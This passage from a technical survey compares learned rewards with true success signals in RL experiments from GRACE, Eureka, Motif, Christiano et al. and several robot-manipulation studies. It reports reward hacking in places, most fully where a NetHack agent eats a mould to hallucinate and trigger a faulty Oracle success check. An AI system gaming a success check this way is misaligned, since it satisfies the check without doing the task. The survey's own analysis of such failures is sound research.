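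Comparing several arms further increases the number of runs needed. With five arms measured against the oracle, each at the usual 5% error rate, the chance of at least one false alarm can approach 25%. The simplest correction divides the error rate by the number of comparisons, here to 1% each, which widens the intervals. Patterson and colleagues suggest asking a narrower question instead. A study of replacement could choose one main comparison in advance, the learned reward against the oracle, and use the other arms to explain the result.

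## Replacing the true reward in games and simulated control

Sapora and colleagues made this comparison directly in their GRACE experiments on BabyAI. On each of 20 levels, they used PPO to train one agent on the true sparse reward and another on a reward program that a language model had written from eight expert trajectories. Both agents had the same network, PPO code and hyperparameters. A third agent learned with GAIL, whose discriminator had 2,000 expert trajectories per level. With only eight, GAIL's success rate was near zero on most levels. They trained every agent for ten million steps and then measured its true success rate.

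### Twenty BabyAI levels

The table lists the levels in order of how well PPO did on the true reward.

| Level | True sparse reward | GRACE | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten easiest levels | 0.96–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.35–1.00 |
| OpenMatchingDoor | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| GoToDoor | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| GoToLocalS8N7 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.39 |
| OpenDoorLoc | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| PickupDist | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
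| Open | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| PickupLoc | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Pickup | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| PlaceBetween | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| SortColors | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The learned reward scored higher than the true one on seven levels, the same on nine and lower on four. By itself, that split is little evidence that either reward is better. If each of the 11 differences were equally likely to favor either reward, a split at least this uneven would occur 55% of the time.

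Seven of the nine ties are at 1.00, where both agents always succeed and neither reward can show an advantage. The other two are at 0.09 and 0.00, where neither agent learned the task.

On the ten easiest levels, the learned reward was an adequate replacement, since PPO reached at least 0.98 with it. On the six hardest, neither reward got PPO above 0.32. This is disappointing for the learned reward, because graded feedback should help most when success is rare. Without a hand-written dense reward for comparison, we cannot tell whether the programs gave poor guidance or this agent could not have learned these levels from any reward in ten million steps.

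The two rewards gave clearly different results only on the four levels in between, and the learned reward won three of them by wide margins. These four levels account for the whole difference in the averages, 0.71 for GRACE and 0.68 for the true reward, because the gains and losses on the other 16 cancel exactly.

In a multi-task version, the language model wrote one reward program that takes both the instruction and the state as input. With this program, PPO reached a success rate of 0.92, compared with 0.95 with the true reward and 0.31 with GAIL. The true reward's average on the single levels was far below 0.95, so the multi-task mix probably leaves out most of the hard levels.

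Sapora and colleagues designed PlaceBetween, OpenMatchingDoor and SortColors so that the language model could not have seen them in training. The learned reward did not beat the true reward on any of the three and did much worse on one. The code for the other 17 levels, including the success conditions, is public, so the model may have partly remembered what it was meant to learn from the demonstrations. Three levels are too few to confirm this, especially since every agent failed on two of them.

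### Does it match or outperform the true reward?

Sapora and colleagues conclude that GRACE "matches or outperforms" both GAIL and PPO with the true sparse reward. On BabyAI, GRACE matches or outperforms GAIL on all 20 levels, but part of that advantage may come from the input. GAIL's discriminator was a vision-language model that worked from images, while GRACE's reward programs could read the exact type and colour of every object from the grid.

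The claim about the true reward is too strong. It fails on four of the levels. The losses on Pickup and OpenRedBlueDoors are only one or two percentage points, but the loss on OpenMatchingDoor is 44 points. "Outperforms" also rests almost entirely on the gains on OpenDoorLoc, GoToLocalS8N7 and GoToDoor, so it matters whether those gains would hold in a better-controlled comparison.

The BabyAI table gives one success rate per agent and level, without confidence intervals. A single PPO run that converged to a poor policy could produce even the 61-point gap on OpenDoorLoc, so repeating the three levels with ten or more seeds could change the conclusion.

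Reward scale could also change the result. The red ball program gives a reward of 100 for success, whereas BabyAI's default reward is at most 1, and the published PPO settings do not list reward normalisation. By the end of training on OpenDoorLoc, the agent with the true reward succeeded in 39% of its episodes, or about two and a half times in every batch of 640 steps, so it had enough successes to learn from. A plausible reason it did not do better is that the PPO settings did not suit a small, sparse reward. Repeating the run with the true reward multiplied by 100 would be an easy way to test this.

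Ending episodes on success is less likely to have inflated GRACE's scores. The red ball program gives the agent a reason to delay the ending, and if the programs for other levels are similar, their agents did well despite that incentive. But ending on success can hide a program that rewards the wrong goal. For example, an agent rewarded for approaching any door could learn to visit them all. It would eventually reach the right one, and if wrong doors don't end the episode, the level would count a success.

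GRACE uses final expert states as positive examples, and these are in effect success labels. Its scores still show that a handful of labelled successes can replace a success check on every training episode. That is useful, but it is a weaker result than inferring the goal from raw behaviour. The number of examples also matters. In the published conference version, Sapora and colleagues tested how often the programs ranked new expert and random states correctly. With eight random trajectories, accuracy was 59% with one expert trajectory, 81% with four and 100% with eight. The number of random trajectories mattered less, since one was enough for 95% accuracy when there were eight expert trajectories.

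On this evidence, the learned reward can replace the true one on levels that PPO already solves easily, and it may make some moderately hard levels quicker to learn. On GoToDoor, the agent trained on the true reward reached a success rate of 0.74, while the same network reached 0.99 with the learned reward. The agent with the true reward might have caught up with more steps or better settings.

### Reshaping and misread goals

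Sapora and colleagues used the OpenTwoDoors level to examine the effect of added shaping. They describe the original program as correct but unshaped. PPO got stuck when trained on it but did much better after the reshaping described earlier.

The plot compares four successive versions of the learned reward but has no curve for the true reward, so it doesn't show whether training was faster with the reshaped reward than with the oracle. The plot is also puzzling, because a correct, unshaped reward is practically the same as the sparse true reward, and PPO reached 1.00 on this level with the true reward. Either the runs vary a great deal, or the original program was incorrect. The second is quite possible, because GRACE often ignored the order of the doors on this level.

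The reshaping also used training steps that are not included in the final score. The plot shows ten million steps for each of the four versions. If each version had its own run, PPO had already used 30 million steps before the last run began, while the agent with the true reward trained for ten million in total.

The SortColors programs that ignored where the agent dropped the balls could not have affected the results, since no agent ever completed the level. A similar error may have caused the loss on OpenMatchingDoor, where the agent has to open the one door among several that matches the colour of the key in the room. Random agents seldom open a door, so a program that rewards opening any door could separate the expert's final states from the random agents' almost perfectly. Training with PPO on that reward would not teach the agent to match the key's colour. An example of an agent opening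 the wrong door would expose the error, but BabyAI's reward search never collected trajectories from trained agents.

### Three clock tasks on a phone

AndroidWorld is a benchmark in which an agent operates apps on a simulated Android phone. Sapora and colleagues used three of its tasks, which involve running a stopwatch, pausing it and entering a timer. The expert data were recordings of people using the Clock app, 12 for the timer and eight for each stopwatch task. The negative examples came from other apps, such as Calendar, paired with clock instructions. A program could separate much of the expert data from the negative examples just by checking which app was open.

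The timer program they print is much better than that. For a five-minute timer, the agent has to press 5, 0 and 0. The program gives 0.2 when the Timer tab is open, 0.43 once the display shows the 5, 0.67 after the first 0, and 100 when all the digits are right. It therefore both defines success and measures progress sensibly.

Their learning curves compare PPO on the ground-truth reward with PPO on the GRACE reward over 200,000 steps, averaged across the three tasks. The vertical axis runs only from 0.68 to 0.72. The agent, a three-billion-parameter vision-language model, was already nearly perfect on the stopwatch tasks before training, so an average of about 0.70 implies a success rate near 0.1 on the timer. Neither reward changed the average by more than a few points, so the experiment shows that training on the learned reward did no harm, but not that the agent learned much from either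 reward.

### Simulated robots with a dense true reward

Sapora and colleagues also tested GRACE on four walking and hopping robots in MuJoCo, a standard set of simulated control tasks. The true rewards here are dense. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) explains that the rewards in OpenAI Gym's versions of such tasks are computed from distances, positions and velocities, so the agent gets graded feedback throughout. The MuJoCo results therefore test whether one dense reward can replace another.

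The table gives the true return, averaged over five seeds, of agents trained on the true reward. For the other agents, it gives the average true return as a percentage of that figure. Two language models wrote reward programs, and the GAIL and AIRL agents had 200 expert trajectories.

| Robot | True reward | GRACE, GPT-4o | GRACE, Qwen3-Coder | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 97% | 95% | 93% | 92% |
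| Walker | 2,675 | 77% | 83% | 74% | 79% |
| Ant | 6,239 | 91% | 98% | 88% | 69% |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 90% | 92% | 101% | 101% |

GRACE fell short of the true reward on all four robots with both language models, by between 2% and 23%. Some of these gaps could be due to chance, especially on Walker, where the returns of GRACE's agents had a standard deviation of about 600 points. On Humanoid, the gap with GPT-4o is more than four standard errors, so it is almost certainly real. GAIL and AIRL outperformed GRACE on Humanoid and did about as well as the true reward. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model had trouble reasoning over the long lists of numbers that describe Humanoid's state.

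The printed reward program for Hopper gives its largest bonus for positive values of state feature 5, which is forward speed in the usual layout, so the language model had identified the goal of the task from a table of unlabelled numbers. The program's comments also describe a bonus for negative values of the first two features, but the code adds the negative value itself, which is a penalty. Anyone who reads the program can spot this mistake, which would be very hard to find in a neural network. Even with the mistake, GRACE's agents came within 5% of the return achieved with the true reward on Hopper.

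Christiano and colleagues made the same kind of comparison nine years earlier, with rewards learned from people's judgements. A person watched two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A neural network learned a reward that predicted these choices, and the agent trained on that reward while people kept judging new clips. The team used TRPO on eight simulated robot tasks and advantage actor-critic (A2C), a simpler policy-gradient method, on seven Atari games. They removed episode endings that gave the agent information about the task, while GRACE's BabyAI experiments kept them.

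On the simulated robot tasks, agents trained on a reward learned from 700 comparisons came close to those trained on the true reward in all eight tasks, though training was less stable. With 1,400 comparisons generated automatically from the true reward, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped because it gave credit to behaviour that usually comes just before high reward.

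The Atari games were harder. With comparisons generated from the game score, the learned reward matched or nearly matched the true reward on BeamRider and Pong. It reached that level more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and never reached it on SpaceInvaders or Breakout. With 5,500 human comparisons, results were usually similar to those from score-generated comparisons or slightly worse, and on Qbert the agent failed to get past the first level. Each result with human judges comes from a single run.

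Enduro, a racing game, is the task most relevant to sparse rewards. The score rises when the player passes other cars, and an agent exploring at random rarely does this. Comparisons generated from the score did not help, but comparisons from human judges did, because the judges preferred any progress towards passing a car. The agent trained on their choices beat the one trained on the true score. Human judges also helped with the Ant robot, where they had been asked to prefer clips in which it stood upright. In both cases, the useful extra guidance came from the people, not from fitting a reward to comparisons.

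The learned reward also needed updates throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons from the start of training, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and played endless repetitive rallies. The fixed BabyAI programs did not need such updates on the easy levels, probably because reaching a ball is easier to define than playing Pong well.

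Later work covered both games and simulated control. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) added expert demonstrations to human preferences and trained a deep Q-learning agent on nine games. The agent outperformed humans on two games without the game's reward, but there were also cases of reward hacking. Apple's *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* cut the number of comparisons to 50. On two simulated walking tasks, agents reached 83% and 66% of their performance with the true reward, up from 38% and 21% without the paper's method.

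### NetHack and an unreliable success check

NetHack is a long and difficult dungeon game, and researchers usually measure play by the game's score. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, trained PPO agents on a reward learned from a language model's preferences. The game often displays a short message such as "The door opens." They showed Llama 2 pairs of these messages, asked which was better for the player, and trained a network $r_\phi$ to predict the answers. The agent's reward for a message was

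$$r_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{1}[r_\phi \ge \epsilon]\;\frac{r_\phi}{N^\beta}$$

where $N$ counts how often the message has appeared in the episode so far. The first factor removes rewards below a threshold $\epsilon$, which are mostly noise. Dividing by $N^\beta$ makes repetition less profitable, so an agent can't do well by causing the same event over and over.

Agents trained on this learned reward alone achieved a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself. The score is fairly dense, so this wasn't a test against a yes-or-no signal. Agents trained on the score hurried down into the dungeon, where points are easier to collect and monsters are more dangerous, while those trained on the learned reward fought more, gained experience and lived longer. Agents trained on the sum of the two rewards scored highest.

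Klissarov and colleagues also tested truly sparse rewards, where the agent earned 50 for reaching a given dungeon level and nothing before that. For levels three and four, PPO with the true reward never succeeded, while PPO with the learned reward alone made substantial progress. For level two, which is much easier, the learned reward sped up learning, but an agent with the true reward and a novelty bonus ended with a higher success rate. These results fit the theory better than the results on GRACE's hard levels do, because the learned reward helped most where success was too rare for PPO to find using the true reward.

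The learned reward benefited indirectly from the true one. The messages came from games that ten agents played at intervals during a billion steps of training on the game score. Llama 2 never saw those scores, and some of the events were as ordinary as bumping into a wall, but agents without that training would probably have produced fewer examples of real progress. Llama 2's prompt also included a hint that going down the dungeon was good. Without such hints, agents still did well on the game score, but not as well as with them.

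The hardest task was to find the Oracle, a character (unrelated to a success oracle) who lives more than five levels down. With the true and learned rewards combined, PPO succeeded in about 30% of episodes. No earlier method had come close to this without human demonstrations. But the agent almost never left the first level. It had learned to wait for a certain poisonous mould, kill it and eat it to cause hallucinations. It then stood peacefully near another monster until that monster appeared to be the Oracle, and the game's check recorded a success.

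Here the supposedly true reward produced the false positive. An agent trained on that reward alone never discovered the loophole because it never survived long enough under the right conditions. The learned reward taught the agent the necessary skills, and the combined reward encouraged it to use them to exploit the loophole. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition" because neither reward produced the behaviour by itself. When they changed the check to reject successes during hallucination, the agent still did well, though its success rate was lower. Slightly rewording the prompt for Llama 2 also changed the behaviour, and the agent trained on the resulting reward went down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle.

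A success oracle is code and can contain errors, which complicates the idea of matching it. These errors may stay hidden while agents are too weak to reach them. A learned reward that makes a PPO agent more capable can reveal them, and a comparison that counts only recorded successes would make the result look like an improvement.

### Eureka: rewards selected by true success

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) uses GPT-4 to write reward programs for 29 simulated robot tasks, 20 of which involve a pair of robot hands. It searches over programs and trains agents on them with PPO, as GRACE does, but unlike GRACE it gives the language model the environment's code and a task description, and selects programs by true performance.

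In each round, GPT-4 writes 16 programs and PPO trains an agent on each one that runs. The search keeps the program whose agent scores highest on the true measure of success. GPT-4 then receives that program, its agent's true scores during training and the value of each part of the reward, and writes 16 new versions. Each task gets five independent searches of five rounds each, so the oracle grades up to 400 training runs per task.

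Ma and colleagues report as their main result that Eureka's rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, because they count nine locomotion and manipulation tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks as equal to or better than the human reward, which makes 24 out of 29. They kept the PPO settings that the benchmark's designers had tuned for the human rewards, so the comparison, if anything, favoured the human rewards.

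Ma and colleagues also trained PPO directly on the true measure, which for the two-handed tasks is a plain yes-or-no check of success. On the nine other tasks, they used that agent as the zero point of a scale:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{sparse}}{|\text{human} - \text{sparse}|}$$

A reward program would score 0 if training on it worked only as well as training on the true measure, and 1 if it matched a human reward that worked better than the true measure. Eureka did at least as well as the human rewards on all nine tasks, so it also beat direct training on the true measure wherever the human reward did.

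That is good evidence that a well-chosen dense reward trains PPO better than the measure used to choose it. The measure was still needed, because Eureka could not have picked the best of its programs without it. The agent trained on the true measure also had five runs with fixed settings, while the learned reward came from a search through hundreds. Spending some of that effort on tuning PPO for the sparse signal would have made the baseline stronger, though probably not on tasks where a random agent never succeeds.

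## Learned rewards from images in robot training

The reward programs from GRACE and Eureka mostly read exact positions, speeds or object types from a simulator. A robot outside the laboratory usually has only cameras and its own joint sensors, so its reward has to be computed from images. Most experiments with image-based rewards have been addition tests.

### Teaching a model to recognise progress

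Two image-based rewards tested with PPO were learned mainly from labels that only a simulator could supply. *Rewarding DINO* uses a model that takes two camera images and a sentence describing the task, and returns one number. Pretrained networks turn the images and the sentence into features, and training changes only a small network that takes those features as input. The training data are 770 trajectories with about 169,000 distinct steps, most of them from Meta-World+, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening doors and pressing buttons. A hand-written function labels each step with a dense reward. In some trajectories the arm moves at random. In others it follows an expert policy but switches to random moves whenever the task is solved, so the data also include examples of the arm undoing its work.

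The model learns from pairs of moments in the same task, with a ranking loss like the one SORS applies to whole trajectories. Let $\Delta s$ be the score of one moment minus the score of the other, and let $y$ be 1 if the first moment has the higher hand-written reward and −1 if it has the lower. The loss is

$$\ell = \log\big(1 + \exp(-y\,\Delta s/\tau)\big)$$

with $\tau = 2$. If the scores differ by 4 in the right direction, the loss is 0.13, and if they differ by 4 in the wrong direction, it is 2.13. Training skips pairs with equal rewards. Because the loss depends only on differences, adding 10 to every score changes nothing. Anyone who uses the score as a shaping potential therefore has to choose an offset, and Müller and Kudenko's experiments showed how much that choice can matter.

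In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) put more effort into examples of failure. They divided picking up and placing an object into five phases (reach, grasp, lift, move and place) and deliberately disturbed a simulated arm as it carried them out. Shifting the grasp target makes the gripper close on air, and twisting the arm during transport makes it drop the object. The progress label, between 0 and 1, rises until the mistake and then decays. In a recovery episode, it drops at a collision and rises again once the arm gets past the obstacle. They combined these episodes with others from three existing datasets and used the total of about 26,600 to fine-tune a four-billion-parameter vision-language model, which estimates progress from the current image and two earlier ones.

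Both models did well on familiar tasks. On new trajectories, the ranking model ordered more than 80% of pairs correctly when the hand-written rewards differed by 0.06 to 0.7 of the full range. Accuracy fell for larger gaps, partly because the model cannot detect exactly when an object slips from the gripper, and a slip changes the reward far more than the image. The progress estimates of Fang and colleagues had an average error of 0.081, compared with 0.230 for the best existing model they tested. Without failures in the training data, the error rose to 0.131. It was 0.044 on LIBERO, which had contributed 1,825 episodes to the dataset, but 0.259 on recordings of real robots.

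Such averages are a poor measure of how well a score can guide an agent from one step to the next. *Rewarding DINO* reports that the model ordered the moments of expert trajectories much better than those of random ones, where rewards stay low and differ only slightly. An untrained PPO agent behaves almost randomly, so the score is least reliable early in training, when guidance is most useful.

A small control experiment in *DenseReward* points to the same problem. At each step the simulator tried 28 possible moves, the model scored each resulting image, and the arm made the move with the highest score. Over 15 steps of up to 5 cm in every direction, the gripper's closest approach to the object averaged about 23 cm. The competing models did worse, at 27 to 36 cm. One short move changes true progress very little, so a scoring error that looks small over a whole episode can easily give the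 worse of two moves the higher score.

Unfamiliar tasks are harder still. The ranking model had learned to score opening a drawer, but when *Rewarding DINO* tested it on closing one, its accuracy on pairs fell from 0.93 to 0.51, about the same as chance. The test was harsh because the benchmark's reward for closing a drawer is nearly binary and stays at 0 for most random behaviour, while the model's scores vary throughout. On expert trajectories alone, agreement in ranking fell less, from 0.94 to 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match.

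### What PPO gained from the scores

*Rewarding DINO* trained PPO from scratch on eight of the tasks used to train the reward model. One set of agents received only the binary success signal, another received that signal plus potential-based shaping from the learned score, and a third received the benchmark's hand-written dense reward. All trained for up to one million steps with a standard library's default PPO settings. The agents received gripper and object positions directly from the simulator, so only the learned reward depended on camera images.

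The paper plots the fraction of runs solved over time and describes the outcome in general terms. PPO solved most of the tasks only with the hand-written reward or the learned potential. It also solved some tasks, such as closing a window, with the sparse reward. Assembly was the only task that no agent solved, and since even the hand-written reward failed there, the result is not evidence about the quality of the learned score.

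"Solved" here means that the policy succeeded in ten test episodes in a row. Each agent was tested every 50,000 steps, and its run stopped as soon as it passed. An agent with a constant true success rate of 80% would pass any single test about 11% of the time, but would have a 90% chance of passing at least one of the 20 tests in a million steps. The rule is the same for all three rewards, so it doesn't favour the learned one. But it measures how soon an agent becomes good, and a run that stops at its first perfect test can't show whether the policy would later have got worse.

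No agent in the experiment was trained on the learned score alone, so the experiment tests only the effect of adding that score to the success signal. The paper presents the model as a possible direct replacement for hand-written dense rewards, and the results support that for guidance. The experiment does not test whether the model could also replace the success signal. The model never learned to detect success, and because training skipped equal pairs, nothing taught it to give all completed states the same score. It learned to provide guidance by copying hand-written rewards for the same eight tasks. An engineer who has those rewards in a simulator could use them directly, and would need the image-based copy only where the simulator's information is missing, as on a real robot.

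Fang and colleagues started from a stronger policy, a version of π0 that had already learned from LIBERO demonstrations, and fine-tuned it with PPO. The policy chooses five actions at a time, and after each group the reward model scores the robot's progress. The combined reward is

$$r_t = \alpha\, r_t^{\text{sim}} + \beta\, r_t^{\text{model}}, \qquad \alpha = 1, \quad \beta = \frac{5}{T_{\max}}$$

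where $r^{\text{sim}}$ is the simulator's success reward and $T_{\max}$ is the maximum length of an episode. If the limit is 500 steps, the model gives at most 100 scores per episode, each with a weight of 0.01. The learned part can therefore add up to at most 1, the same as the reward for success. Without discounting, no failed episode can earn more than a successful one.

Even with this limit, the policy with the highest return may not be the one that succeeds most often, because the score is added directly instead of as a potential. Suppose success ends the episode. A policy that always holds the object just short of its target, at a score of 0.8, collects nearly 0.8 per episode. Another policy succeeds after 100 steps in half its episodes, earning about 1.1 each time, and makes almost no progress in the rest, earning about 0.1. It averages 0.6, so PPO would push training toward the policy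 that never succeeds. Starting from a competent policy makes this outcome less likely, since the robot can already finish the task.

The learning curves show the success rate during fine-tuning, measured over 500 test episodes per checkpoint. Fang and colleagues describe PPO with the added score as only "competitive or improved" compared with PPO using the success reward alone. At a success rate of 90%, 500 episodes leave an uncertainty of about 2.6 percentage points either way, and differences between training runs add to that. The benefit may have been small because the starting policy already succeeded often enough to learn from the sparse reward. But in Wu and colleagues' single PPO run on LIBERO, a success-probability reward helped much more than the yes-or-no signal. The two studies used different policies, reward models and training budgets, so they don't establish how much a dense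 reward adds on LIBERO.

For a real robot arm, Fang and colleagues switched to DSRL, a method that leaves the pretrained policy unchanged and learns to choose the noise that the policy turns into an action. They trained it with soft actor-critic. The reward at every step until success was the model's score minus 1, which penalises delay. With this reward, successes rose from six to eight out of ten when stacking cups, and from four to seven out of ten when putting a ball in a basket. These results are encouraging after only about 20 and 10 practice episodes, respectively, but ten trials per policy are too few to rule out chance.

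### When the success signal is also learned

A robot can also practise inside a *world model*, a network that predicts what the camera would show after each action. The predicted video has no simulator state behind it, so training cannot use a true success check. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou et al., 2026) trained robot policies this way on LIBERO and compared two learned rewards. One was a small classifier that took a predicted image and returned 1 if it classified the task as complete and 0 otherwise. The other was a vision-language model that rated progress from 0 to 10 using four consecutive images.

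Both rewards were learned from success labels. For the dense reward, every image in a failed episode received level 0. In a successful episode, the levels rose from 1 to 9 as the first success approached, and completed states received 10. An image of the gripper near an object can occur in both kinds of episode, so the model predicts a level in between. Its score therefore combines how close success usually is with how likely it is.

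The training algorithm was *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which keeps PPO's clipped probability ratio but has no critic. It runs a group of attempts at the same task and calculates each attempt's advantage by comparing its reward with those of the others. In Jiang and colleagues' version, every step of an attempt has the same advantage, so a dense reward can't indicate which steps within an attempt were good. It can still distinguish between failed attempts, whereas a yes-or-no reward gives no signal when every attempt in the group fails.

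Success rates rose faster at first with the dense reward, but both rewards led to about the same final performance. The dense reward also made practice about three times slower, because the large model had to score the images. To save computing time, the dense reward would have had to cut the number of practice episodes by about two thirds. Jiang and colleagues chose the small classifier for all their main experiments.

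Those main experiments compare a learned success signal with the true one, but the policy trained on the learned signal had far more practice. Both policies started with one demonstration per task and an average success rate of 40.5%. GRPO with 2,500 episodes in the real simulator raised the rate to 44.6%. Using the same number of episodes to train the world model, then practicing inside it, raised the rate to 69.5%. The second policy never trained directly on the true success signal, but its result reflects the value of the extra imagined episodes more than the quality of the classifier.

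Training in a world model has its own form of reward hacking, in which the video shows a successful grasp where the real gripper would have missed, and the classifier rewards it. During training, success in the world model could keep rising while success in the real simulator lagged behind. Jiang and colleagues corrected this by collecting 1,000 episodes with the improved policy and updating the world model on them. On two of the task groups, this gave an average success rate of 82.5%, compared with 77.5% when all 2,500 episodes came from the original policy.

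### A bonus from the robot's own successes and failures

Success visitation matching needs neither hand-written rewards nor a large pretrained reward model. Tsao and colleagues sort the robot's own episodes into successes and failures and ask how much more common each step is among the successes. Their reward is

$$r(s,a) = r^{\text{out}}(s) + \lambda\,\mathrm{clip}_\beta\!\left(\log\frac{\hat w^+(s,a)}{\hat w^-(s,a)}\right)$$

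where $r^{\text{out}}$ is the true success reward, and $\hat w^+$ and $\hat w^-$ are the frequencies of the state and action in successful and failed episodes at that point in time. The clip limits the logarithm to between $-\beta$ and $\beta$. If a certain grasp occurs in 30% of successes and 10% of failures, the logarithm is about 1.1. With the weight $\lambda = 0.05$ used on LIBERO, the robot earns a bonus of about 0.055 for that step. A step that is three times as common among failures costs it the same amount.

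With camera images, exact states almost never repeat, so a classifier must replace counting. If it is trained on equally many steps from successes and failures, and gives the grasp a probability $f = 0.75$ of coming from a success, then $f/(1-f) = 3$, which is the ratio of the grasp's frequency in successes to its frequency in failures. The reward therefore has the same form as AIRL's $\log D - \log(1-D)$, with the robot's own successes in place of expert demonstrations.

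Without equal sampling, nearly everything the robot does is penalized when successes are rare. If only 5% of the episodes succeed and the classifier is trained on steps in that proportion, a step that is equally common in successful and failed episodes gets a logarithm of about −2.9 instead of 0. Equal sampling changed the average only slightly across one group of seven LIBERO tasks, but it was essential for good results on three of them.

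Tsao and colleagues' theorem applies when each action has a fixed result. If the robot reaches a state from which it can no longer succeed, the bonus takes its lowest value, $-\lambda\beta$, at every remaining step, because no successful episode can have passed through that state at that time. With $n$ steps left, the state is worth exactly $-\lambda\beta n$. If success is still possible, the robot also loses at most $\lambda\beta$ per step but can earn 1 for success, so the best route is worth at least $1 - \lambda\beta n$. However large the bonus, the best policy therefore always keeps success within reach, and so eventually succeeds whenever success was possible at the start.

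This guarantee is narrower than the one for potential-based shaping, which preserves the order of all policies even when outcomes involve chance. Here, chance can let a less successful policy earn more reward. Suppose one route succeeds 90% of the time and another 80%, but the second includes ten extra steps that the classifier rates at 0.9. Those steps add about 0.11 each, or 1.1 in total, while the lower success rate reduces the expected reward by only 0.1. A policy that maximises the combined reward therefore takes the worse route. The proof also relies on exact counts, and a classifier that generalises between similar images can make mistakes that counts would not.

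Despite these risks, the experiments showed large gains. Tsao and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained policies on 16 LIBERO kitchen tasks, with initial success rates of 1% to 55%. They used DSRL and *residual reinforcement learning*, which adds a learned correction to each action of the pretrained policy. Both methods trained with soft actor-critic, and results were averaged over three seeds. With the bonus, final success rates were consistently above 80%. With residual learning, the robot either needed at most half as many steps as with the alternatives or ended with a clearly higher success rate. On three tasks in another kitchen simulator, RoboCasa, the robot reached about 90% success with the bonus, while the success reward alone and the competing bonuses produced no improvement.

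The roughly twofold speed-up mentioned earlier comes from π0 on four LIBERO tasks, where it already succeeded in 10% to 30% of episodes. A pretrained policy like this supplies the first successes, which both the classifier and the critic need. On the hardest kitchen task, where the success rate was 1%, the 20 episodes collected before training would have included a success only about 18% of the time. In most runs, the robot must therefore find its first success without useful guidance from the bonus.

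On a real robot arm, the bonus also raised success rates to over 80% on three tasks (placing a toy corn cob in a pot, opening a drawer and covering a knife with a cloth). Success rates on the first two did not improve when the robot trained on the success reward alone. Faster learning also means that a person has fewer episodes to label.

The classifier learns a good deal from failed episodes. In a separate simulated task, Tsao and colleagues gradually replaced the failures in its negative examples with successes, and learning slowed as the share of failures fell. Regularly updating the successes also matters. A variant that used only successes from the initial episodes as positive examples did worse than the full method when fine-tuning pretrained policies.

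### Training without the success reward

The same paper includes a test of replacing the success reward with a learned one, on two tasks from Robomimic, a benchmark of simulated manipulation with human demonstrations. The robot learned from scratch with 200 successful demonstrations, using RLPD, an algorithm that learns from a mixture of demonstrations and the agent's own experience. One agent received only the success reward, another the success reward plus the visitation bonus, and a third only GAIL's reward, which never used the success signal. The agents with GAIL's reward and with the bonus performed almost identically, and both did much better than the agent with the success reward alone.

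All three agents had access to the demonstrations, so the learned reward's advantage did not come from data the others lacked. Tsao and colleagues suggest that the two learned rewards were nearly the same. The policy failed at first, so both GAIL's classifier and theirs compared demonstrations with failures. They also suspect that the tasks were simple enough for a few successful examples to define success. Like any GAIL result, this is evidence for training the reward and policy together, not for the finished reward on its own.

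*Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* offers a fixed reward instead. It starts from a policy that imitates demonstrations by removing noise from random actions. Inside the policy, a network assigns each action an *energy*, which is low for actions that the expert would be likely to choose. Suppose the expert chooses actions with probability proportional to $\exp(Q^*(s,a)/\alpha)$, where $Q^*$ is the long-run value of taking the action and $\alpha$ sets how random the choice is. A perfectly trained network then gives

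$$E(s,a) = -\frac{Q^*(s,a)}{\alpha} + c(s)$$

The energy ranks the actions within a state correctly, but it can't be used to compare states because the term $c(s)$ is unknown. Demonstrations show which actions the expert prefers in each state, but not how good the state is.

The corrected reward compares each action with 16 random ones in the same state:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16} E(s,a'_i) - E(s,a)$$

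The unknown term cancels, leaving roughly how much better the action is than a random one. This reward can still mislead an agent that plans over many steps. It is highest where a good choice matters most, such as when the robot is lining up a nut with a peg, so the agent might gain by staying there instead of finishing. The paper acknowledges that terms depending only on the state can change the best policy, which may explain why adding the sparse success reward still helped.

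The near-match with a dense ground-truth reward described earlier came after 200,000 steps of soft actor-critic on two Robomimic tasks: fitting a square nut onto a peg and passing a hammer between two arms. Training with the sparse reward alone was slow and noisy at first. In a sensitivity test on the nut task, the agent trained with the recovered energy reward had a success rate of 95.3%, the same as the original policy, which had only imitated the demonstrations.

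The success oracle also had a small role in these replacement runs, because the critic stopped counting future rewards when the environment reported success. This leak of oracle information probably made the task harder. Good actions usually earn a positive corrected reward, so finishing the task meant giving up further reward.

Both replacement tests used rewards computed from the simulator's state. The image-based scores from *Rewarding DINO* and *DenseReward* and the image-based bonus from Tsao and colleagues were never tested without the true success signal. The table lists the comparisons, with the two parts of the energy study shown separately.

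| Study | Algorithm | Source of the learned reward | Type of test | Speed | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rewarding DINO* | PPO | Hand-written dense rewards | Addition, as a potential | Solved tasks within a million steps that the sparse reward did not | Most of eight tasks solved, assembly never |
| Fang and colleagues, LIBERO | PPO | Mostly simulated progress labels | Addition | Similar or better | Similar or better |
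| Fang and colleagues, real arm | DSRL | Mostly simulated progress labels | Addition | Same practice budget for both | 80% against 60%, and 70% against 40% |
| Jiang and colleagues | GRPO | Success labels | Learned dense reward against learned success classifier | Faster early, but practice about three times slower to run | About equal |
| Tsao and colleagues, π0 | DSRL | The robot's successes and failures | Addition | About half the steps to 90% success | Both reached 90% |
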